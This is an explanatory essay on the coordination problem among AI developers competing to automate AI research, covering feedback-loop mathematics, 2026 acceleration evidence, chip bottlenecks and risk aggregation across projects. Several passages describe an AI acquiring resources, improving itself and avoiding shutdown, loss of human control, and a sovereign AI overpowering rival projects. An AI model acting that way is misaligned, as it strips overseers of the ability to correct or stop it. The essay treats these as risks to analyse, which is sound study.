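# Preventing or steering an intelligence explosion: the coordination problem among competing AI developers

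## The intelligence explosion and Dewey's claim about coordination

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. In 2013 Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at the University of Oxford, argued that most of the paths AI development could take would reach the intelligence needed for such an explosion, so avoiding one would take significant coordination. Several companies are now competing to automate AI research. Holding back together is a coordination problem because each company's best choice depends on what the others do, and separate choices can leave all of them worse off.

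### How an explosion would work

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

Researchers now expect something more gradual. They speak of automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of designing, training and testing new AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, have in mind an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the authors, so the warning comes partly from inside the companies it concerns. The group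 concentrates on software, because better hardware has to wait years for factories, while a better model can go back to work in the laboratory almost at once. The loop runs like this:

1. A company trains a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The company runs many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands.
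3. This workforce finds better training methods, better data and cheaper ways to run models.
4. The next model does a larger share of the research and does it better, and the same chips support more copies of it. The company returns to step 2 with a bigger workforce.

Older technologies also had feedback loops, such as engineers using computer chips to design new chips. But people did most of the work in each cycle, and the number of people was limited. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research and development AI does while people supervise only at a high level. In March 2026 it was 1% of the work, and by August it was 26%.

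Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, each time the total research done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over one doubling, so the next takes about 70% as long. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows only about 1.6-fold, and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the workforce doubles along with the work required, so progress keeps a steady pace.

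Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. These conditions may well not hold, because the estimates come from limited data, and a shortage of chips for experiments or a few tasks that are hard to speed up could delay the rest (see "Why many lines of AI development lead to the same capability").

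### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Until METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), people outside the AI companies had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

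The figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Because of competition, then, rivals and governments already lack some of the data they would need to agree on how near the danger is.

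A doubling of overall AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra (2026) calculates the size of that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; she works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability is the product of training compute (chips and electricity) and software advances. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Software advances depend on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

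Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which is met when the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the determination rests on what Anthropic expects of future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

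Also on 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's report shifted their forecasts more than anything else did, so they do not independently confirm it. Their record on this question is not reassuring either, since less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model gave under 4% to an acceleration this large by November. Their forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the purpose of coordination would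 be to bring one about.

### Who would have to coordinate

A frontier developer is a company or state programme able to build models at or near the highest capability of the time. As of December 2026, the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. METR has piloted risk assessments with all of these companies except xAI, but its study of acceleration covers only Anthropic, so it is not evidence that the others are moving at the same speed.

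In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China's leadership treats AI as a national priority. Between them, the two governments have authority over all these companies, and either could, in principle, order its own developers to stop.

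### Dewey's argument

Dewey gave the talk at TEDxVienna on 2 November 2013. His employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, had announced it as "Intelligence Explosion and the Long-Term Future of AI". The source for his claim about coordination is a paraphrase in *Daniel Dewey on the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the technology website 33rd Square. In the website's words, the kind of intelligence that could set off an explosion "seems to lie along most developmental paths" open to researchers, and avoiding explosions "would require significant coordination".

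33rd Square quotes Dewey as saying that an outside observer of an explosion might notice no physical change and "might just see a series of programs writing more capable programs". Software had historically improved many areas of computing about as much as hardware had, so an explosion might need no new machines. This makes coordination harder, because parties to an agreement would be trying to limit something that leaves few traces outside the data centre.

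*What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, a set of slides by Dewey (2014), traces an accidental path to catastrophe that begins when somebody gives a badly chosen goal to a system extremely good at inference and planning. Acquiring resources, improving itself and avoiding being switched off would help the system achieve almost any goal, so it does these things, and the side effects become global. Dewey added that such an accident becomes likely over many uses. Chan and colleagues share the concern about losing control. They also worry that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, and that a company or state that got far enough ahead could escape every check on its power. But they expect large benefits too, such as medical cures arriving years or decades early, which is one reason a shared decision to hold back is hard to reach.

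Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Most paths of AI development lead to the kind of intelligence that an explosion needs. (See "Why many lines of AI development lead to the same capability".)
2. Several independent developers are on those paths. (See "How risk adds up across many developers".)
3. Each of them has reason to go on if the others do. (See "What kind of game competing developers are in".)
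4. So one developer's restraint does not prevent an explosion. (See "How risk adds up across many developers", which includes Dewey's own later model of the risk.)
5. So prevention needs joint restraint for as long as the danger lasts. (See the four sections from "What an agreement could limit" to "Verification and the time left to respond to cheating".)

The developers may not be independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Followers who rely partly on the leader's discoveries would slow down if the leader stopped, so one company's restraint would achieve more than the argument implies. It would still not prevent an intelligence explosion if the followers could do the remaining work themselves.

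There is good evidence that developers feel competitive pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals without "closing the loop" (having AI improve AI). Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying of the stricter safety measures it recommends for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A prospectus is written for investors, and a company has an interest in telling them that it means to win. Even so, both statements are compatible with a willingness to stop if everyone stopped, and the calls for a slowdown that several company leaders made in 2026 also suggest such a willingness (see "Agreement among companies").

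The conclusion that lone restraint is futile also depends on the number of developers. If three developers each continue only because the others do, and one stops, the remaining two still have each other as a reason to continue. With only two developers, if one stops, the other no longer has a rival to fear and may lose its reason to continue. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise when there are two parties: that each would continue even if the other stopped, perhaps because being first is so valuable. There are enough companies for the weaker premise to suffice, but it may not suffice for the United States and China.

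One natural end point for the danger is when developers know how to run the loop safely. Restraint that collapsed after two years would only postpone the explosion, though the delay could be valuable if safety researchers used it well. Dewey did not regard the necessary coordination as hopeless. The 2014 slides describe planning and carrying out a complete solution as "probably too hard" and instead recommend incremental work guided by three questions: how well informed people will be about the risks, how coordinated they will be, and how much they will know about technical safety.

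### Preventing, pacing and steering

Dewey's claim is about prevention, which means that no developer lets the loop run as far as an explosion. Two less demanding aims, pacing and steering, are easy to confuse with it. Pacing slows the rate of capability progress without stopping it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Steering tries to influence what the process produces and who controls it, without changing its speed. Its tools include public funding for safety research, isolated networks for automated AI research, and legal safeguards against a government that turns its own AI on its citizens. Dewey's slides also include steering, listing a "controlled, humane-valued explosion" among the radical solutions.

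One measure can serve more than one aim, as when a speed limit gives researchers more time to work on safety, but the aims differ in how much cooperation they need. Prevention can fail if a single capable developer defects. Pacing can survive some cheating if the others notice before the cheat gets far ahead. Some steering needs no cooperation. For example, Zinner describes Anthropic's plan to record its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for signs of dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. This protects only Anthropic's own laboratory, though, and an explosion could begin in another.

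## Why many lines of AI development lead to the same capability

The number of laboratories that could start an intelligence explosion depends on how many lines of AI development lead to the necessary capability. Dewey's first premise is that most lines do.

### The convergence argument

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) compares an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which have each come about in several separate ways. An outcome that several routes lead to is more likely than any one of the routes, and people tend to underestimate by how much. If each of four independent routes has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%.

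That sum only works if the routes are independent. In 2012 the routes were very different technologies, such as intelligent programs designed from scratch and software copies of scanned human brains. Today the leading developers mostly train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. The remaining routes differ mostly in company and product, so a technical obstacle that stopped one of them could well stop them all.

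The threshold for an intelligence explosion may be fairly low, which would make it easier for many lines of development to reach. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that an explosion needs far less than Good's all-round superior machine, because an AI could be very good at computer science while still being poor at charming people. He also notes that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, which limits how sophisticated the method has to be, although natural selection had between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms to work with on one estimate. He guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between a better program for tidying up other programs and an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. He admits that this guess rests mostly on ignorance.

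By 2026, developers also have a commercial reason to build models with the skills needed to automate AI research. Such a model has to write and debug code, run experiments, read the results and work for hours without help. Banks, drug companies and software firms pay for these same skills. To sell a good coding model that couldn't automate AI research, a developer would have to build one that could write every kind of program except the kind that trains models. This is hard, because training code is mostly ordinary code that moves data, does arithmetic and schedules jobs on a cluster.

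The developer could instead refuse requests for help with AI research and bar its own staff from using the model for that purpose. But the model would still have the capability, and only a rule would prevent its use. A rival with no such rule would benefit from the same skills, and customers would have paid to develop them.

The skills that customers buy may not include the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running. This judgement is harder to test than the ability to write the code for an experiment, and therefore harder to train. The commercial argument is weaker for this kind of judgement, although pharmaceutical and engineering companies would pay for it too.

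### Local and distributed explosions

Even if many developers are approaching the capability, one might reach it first and leave the others behind. Yudkowsky describes two extremes, a local explosion inside a single project and a distributed one across an economy of AI systems.

In the local case, only a few projects lead the field, and they keep their research secret. Their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another. Then one project finds a basic improvement in its algorithms, and its AI begins to get more out of each round of self-improvement than it put in. Most of the gain comes late and suddenly, so a rival that was only seven days behind now faces a system that can shut the rival down.

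In the distributed case, many projects have similar designs, and most of the improvement in any one AI comes from discoveries made elsewhere. An inventor earns more by selling an innovation to everyone than by keeping it. Projects that fall behind catch up because copying takes fewer resources than inventing. Yudkowsky's example is China's economy, which was growing faster than Australia's because China could import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further behind the ancestors of humans because no useful genes crossed from one to the other.

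Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large. If they are large enough, even a tiny lead decides the outcome. But he took the distributed case more seriously after noticing that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

The industry in 2026 has features of both. A handful of companies lead and keep their best methods to themselves, but their systems are similar enough for ideas to carry over, and open-weight models give everyone else something recent to build on. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that those models are about four months behind. If a leader's progress sped up tenfold while its followers kept to today's pace, the followers would still need four months to reach its old position, and by then the leader would have made 40 months of progress at today's rate. If the leader's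 methods spread as quickly as it found them, the followers would speed up too.

To prevent a local explosion, only a few leaders would have to agree, but they would have to do so before any of them started the loop, since the winner would no longer need an agreement. Preventing a distributed explosion would mean restraining far more people, though a single cheat would do less harm. Yudkowsky thought the balance between local and distributed explosions might be close enough for policy to tip it.

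### Closing several routes or one input

Suppose there are four routes to an intelligence explosion, and each attempt to close a route has a 90% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance of closing all four is 0.9^4, or about 66%. With ten routes, it falls to about 35%. A 90% chance of closing all four would require each attempt to work about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that all four routes need the same scarce input, and an attempt to close off that input works with probability 0.9. All four then close together with probability 0.9, and additional routes that need the input don't change that probability. But if one of the four can do without the input, someone has to close it separately, and the chance of closing all four drops to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That single exception removes more than a third of the advantage over closing each route separately.

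Compute is the obvious candidate for such an input. Automated researchers run on chips, and so do most of their experiments. Chips are also hard to make, whereas ideas and model files are easy to copy. Which of the two calculations is realistic depends on how concentrated compute is and how much of it a developer needs.

### Chips as a shared bottleneck

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The group puts China's share at about 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has a larger share of the chips themselves, about 18%, but they are weaker. Epoch AI relied mainly on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, making packaging even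 more concentrated than ownership of the chips.

The gap is also visible at individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated from these how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which Huawei chips would fill them. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028, and in a broad search they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

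China is evidently shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. These figures cover data centres of every kind, but they still put China at over 40% of America's data-centre power, while it has only roughly a seventh of America's AI compute.

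China will probably stay short of compute for some years. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and that Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines and domestic replacements are unlikely before then.

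Ownership could also become more concentrated within the United States. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the two companies to account for half of new capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips to do three to five times as much per watt as the last. This is one analyst's forecast, and it assumes both companies can keep raising the money.

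### Why the bottleneck leaks

All this favours the calculation with a single input. But even a small share of the world's AI chips is a lot of chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI data on more than 60 giant data centres, some of them still under construction. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100s, equivalent to only about 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, which implies a world total of around 44 million. An agreement that covered 99% of that total would leave out the equivalent of 440,000 H100s, more than five times the number Cottier and Bye found at Horinger.

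Total AI computing capacity has also risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a developer with 7% of the leader's compute grew its own stock at that rate, it would have as much as the leader has today in a little over two years. The leader would have more by then, but that does not matter if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability.

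Developers are also getting more work out of each chip. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of compute could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much work, so an automated research workforce would become cheaper to run even if nobody built another data centre.

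Better training methods similarly reduce the compute needed to create a model. If, for illustration, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Whoever enforced a limit on training compute would have to repeatedly lower it to keep the same capability out of reach, and would have to monitor many more data centres each time.

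Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the training and build on somebody else's investment, and no one can recall the copies. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking Chinese releases. People who download these models would still need chips to run a large AI research workforce and its experiments, so the download is far from enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Future releases also depend on compute, because somebody has to train each new model.

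The evidence fits the idea of a single bottleneck fairly well for the first developers to reach the capability, who will likely need enormous computing power that few can afford. With each year after that, the evidence better fits the idea of separate routes. If the capability first becomes possible in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, controlling computing power would be most useful just as the first developers reach it.

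However, those developers already own their chips, and a loop driven by software can run on them, so cutting off new supplies would not stop it. Somebody would have to control how the companies use the chips they have. Concentration makes this more manageable, since most of the owners answer to one government, but it gives neither that government nor the companies a reason to agree.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

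So far we have assumed that the capability leads to an explosion once somebody has it. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks this unlikely. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and he thinks the claim's defenders have come nowhere near justifying it.

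One of his examples is a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad gives four reasons why AI's growth should slow down too:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies poured in more people and money.
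- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot go any faster, the whole is only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits apply. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.
- Ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

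In the semiconductor example, research became 18 times less productive, yet progress continued because the effort going into it grew. In an intelligence explosion, the AI itself would supply the extra effort. It is uncertain whether that effort would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. The estimates of *r* (the returns to research effort) that Chan and colleagues report already take that difficulty into account.

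Even with bottlenecks and delays, AI progress may still speed up a great deal. A tenfold speed-up would be less than some people hope for, but it would fit ten years of progress into one, which is close to what Chan and colleagues are worried about. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in it led to 1.0006 others on average. Because the reaction depended on a few neutrons that arrived late, its intensity doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication from the fast neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow steps such as building chip factories could hold back an intelligence explosion in a similar way and give people time to react. Software improvements that need no new factories could compound much faster, like a reaction driven by the fast neutrons alone.

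The evidence from performance measures depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence. The relevant measure for the loop is how much AI research a system can do, which his examples do not cover.

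Thorstad's argument about how long the growth would last is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability produce large differences in the machines people design, citing Alan Turing as an example. Thorstad replies that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The estimates of *r* also come from a limited period of history, in which people did most of the research, so *r* could be above 1 now and fall below it later.

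How much this matters depends on when the fall comes. If software efficiency doubled five times before the loop faded, the same chips could do 32 times as much work. That is far short of the Nick Bostrom model that Thorstad criticises, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but it could still be enough to give one developer a decisive lead or to produce systems that nobody knows how to control. Premise 1 requires only this shorter kind of explosion, which Thorstad's arguments make less likely but don't come close to ruling out.

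### The bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept far more than Thorstad does. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative, and take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes society. Two of the three had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that classes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

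Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can yet do AI research. Models have improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If models that learn to code well do not also learn to judge what to investigate, the commercial route will not produce a full AI researcher.

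This is a good reason to be cautious about evidence such as METR's, much of which also comes from well-specified tasks, but it is a weaker reason to expect the chasm to last. A first round of tests cannot show a trend, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with better models. The loop also doesn't require an AI that can write a good paper unaided. People can choose the questions while AI does a growing share of everything else, which is roughly how Anthropic describes its own work.

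Their argument about institutions concerns a later stage, when society adopts what AI produces. A new drug needs clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it, and hospitals take time to change. But an AI company can use a better model for its own research as soon as it has one. Progress inside a laboratory could therefore be very fast even while society changes slowly, and the dangers of losing control or of one developer gaining a large lead would begin in the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues would still be right that most of the benefits arrive later than the companies promise.

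They strengthen Dewey's premise on one point. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on restricting AI to a few actors. If they are right, there will be many routes to any given capability, and closing them all will be very hard.

### Fast progress without a software feedback loop

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that progress would be very fast even if AI did not speed up work on its own software. Developers are buying more chips, and each chip can run more copies of better models, so AI labour is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. Once AI can do a researcher's job, the combined research effort of people and AI will grow much faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this growth could produce a century's worth of technological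 progress in a decade.

If the world's capacity to run AI agents kept growing at Li's figure of 4.6-fold a year, an AI workforce would be about 97 times as large after three years, even if models became no more capable. The extra researchers would not make science 97 times as fast, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. But the growth would not depend on *r* being above 1.

The objections to a software explosion do not remove the need to decide how fast to go, but they do affect which measures would work. If progress depends mostly on adding chips, a limit on new chips and data centres would slow it directly and give developers years to negotiate. If software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop of AI improving AI, the loop could continue on existing chips despite the limit.

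## How risk adds up across many developers

If one developer's failure can cause an AI catastrophe, the danger depends on how many developers there are as well as how careful each one is. Dewey discusses this problem in the book chapter *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015). A fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion that leaves people little time to correct mistakes. Dewey writes that if each AI project carries some risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss), humanity's chances of survival "will decay exponentially until the period of risk is ended".

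### Dewey's survival model

If each of *n* projects independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of projects | Survival at 5% risk each | Survival at 2.5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |

Halving the risk of each of the first ten projects improves the chance of survival about as much as cancelling five of them (77.6% survival compared with 77.4%). In this model, safety research and limits on the number of projects are close substitutes. But neither is enough if new projects keep starting. Even at a risk of 0.5% each, the chance of survival falls to 61% after 100 projects.

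There can also be many more projects than companies, since each company trains a series of models. Dewey's 2014 slides are about the risk from many separate uses of a powerful system. If each use had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 37% after 10,000 uses. A company running thousands of automated researchers might reach that number within days.

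In this model, one developer's restraint helps a little. If one of ten developers stops, the chance of survival rises from 60% to 63%. The effect on the chance of an explosion, the subject of premise 4, can be even smaller. If each of ten developers has an even chance of starting the loop, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 1,000. If one developer drops out, that chance rises to about 1 in 500.

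In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger make a related distinction between local solutions, which make one AI system safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI system anywhere is dangerous. Most safety research produces local solutions. A local solution can protect everybody only if an agreement spreads it to the other developers or its owner becomes powerful enough to stop them.

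### Four ways to end the period of risk

Dewey finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk:

- **International coordination.** States agree to restrict dangerous projects or to control them jointly.
- **A sovereign AI.** An AI system acts on its own authority and prevents dangerous projects.
- **An AI-empowered project.** People stay in charge of a project and use its AI to gain enough of an advantage to stop everyone else's.
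- **Another decisive technological advantage.** Some other technology puts one group in the same position.

All of these strategies except international coordination give one actor power over everybody else. The prospect of such power gives actors a reason to race for it. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that planning to take over the world with the first powerful AI would encourage states to militarise the technology.

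Dewey thinks an effective strategy has to work even if governments get involved, because a state might nationalise, regulate or restrict a project. A company with an excellent plan for using its AI responsibly could lose control of the AI to a ministry before carrying out the plan. A strategy could also make use of governments, which will have their own reasons to reduce the danger and more power to do so than any company.

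A strategy also has to allow for developers who cannot or will not do the extra work of keeping a powerful AI under control. A project that skips this work can finish sooner. Suppose researchers discover a method that cuts the risk per project from 5% to 0.5%, and eight of ten developers adopt it. The chance of survival rises from 60% to 87%, but the other two developers account for nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk.

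The order in which projects finish may also matter. If the first project to succeed stops all the others, only its own risk counts. A careful leader with a 2% risk might halt its own project and let a careless follower with a 10% risk finish first, which would raise the overall risk from 2% to 10%. Any company that considers itself careful has a motive to accept this argument, which also assumes that the winner could stop the others and could be trusted with that power.

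### The unilateralist's curse

Developers might start a dangerous project out of self-interest, or just because they mistakenly believe it is safe. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of making that mistake. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one starts the project.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, everyone wants what is best for all, and each party's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus an unbiased random error. A party acts if its estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic party decides for the whole group. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single party would wrongly act about 16% of the time. The chance that at least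 one party does so is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five.

One of their historical examples is the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed that other scientists were close to the same discovery, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat.

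The unilateralist's curse can also block a good agreement. If a treaty takes effect only once all five parties ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, a good treaty has a 41% chance of failing. Requiring unanimity therefore protects against reckless treaties but also blocks many sensible ones.

Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies. The parties could share their evidence, but this is hard when the evidence is itself dangerous or valuable. Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw for similar reasons. Each party could instead demand a wider margin of safety before acting, because a party that is alone in being willing to act has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, the best threshold for action rises from zero for a single party to 0.54 standard deviations for two parties and 1 for four.

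The parties could also vote. With five developers and the same 10% error rate, a majority would wrongly approve the dangerous step less than 1% of the time. But Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the whole undertaking was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave such people out, since each company has already decided that building powerful AI is worthwhile. National laws can restrain the companies within a country, but the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic government sets the most permissive rules.

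Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a historical objection to this argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older institutions may have been so hostile to independent action that the unilateralist's curse brought the amount of it closer to the right level.

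AI companies seem to have the opposite problem. Investors and customers reward them for going ahead, so the unilateralist's curse adds to an existing bias towards action. A leaked document is also a poor comparison for a step that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

### Shared risks and falling risks

So far we have assumed that each project's risk is independent. But the leading developers train similar systems, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their common method is completely safe, and otherwise each project carries a 10% risk. The average risk per project is still 5%, but the chance of surviving 20 projects is 56%, compared with 36% if the risks were independent.

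If the projects' risks were perfectly correlated, all the projects would succeed or all would fail. The total risk would then be 5% however many developers there were, so it would still be 5% if nine out of ten stopped. Correlation lowers the total risk but makes partial restraint less useful, so it weakens premise 2 and strengthens premise 4. It affects the unilateralist's curse in a similar way. If five developers trust the same misleading safety test, the chance that at least one takes the dangerous step could fall from 41% towards 10%, but a vote among them would not help because they would all make the same mistake.

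The risk could also fall as developers learn. If the first project carries a 5% risk and each later project carries a fifth less risk than the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series of projects is about 78%. For the chance of survival to stay above zero, the risk has to fall fast enough that the sum of all future risks is finite. If the risk levels off at even 0.1% per project, the chance of survival approaches zero as the projects continue.

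Later nuclear weapons programmes took less care than the first. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Manhattan Project scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops, and workers in India dropped explosives intended for the country's first nuclear device while assembling it. Late AI developers may likewise know more about safety but spend less on it. Each new system will also be more capable, so ten harmless projects would be only limited evidence that the eleventh would be harmless.

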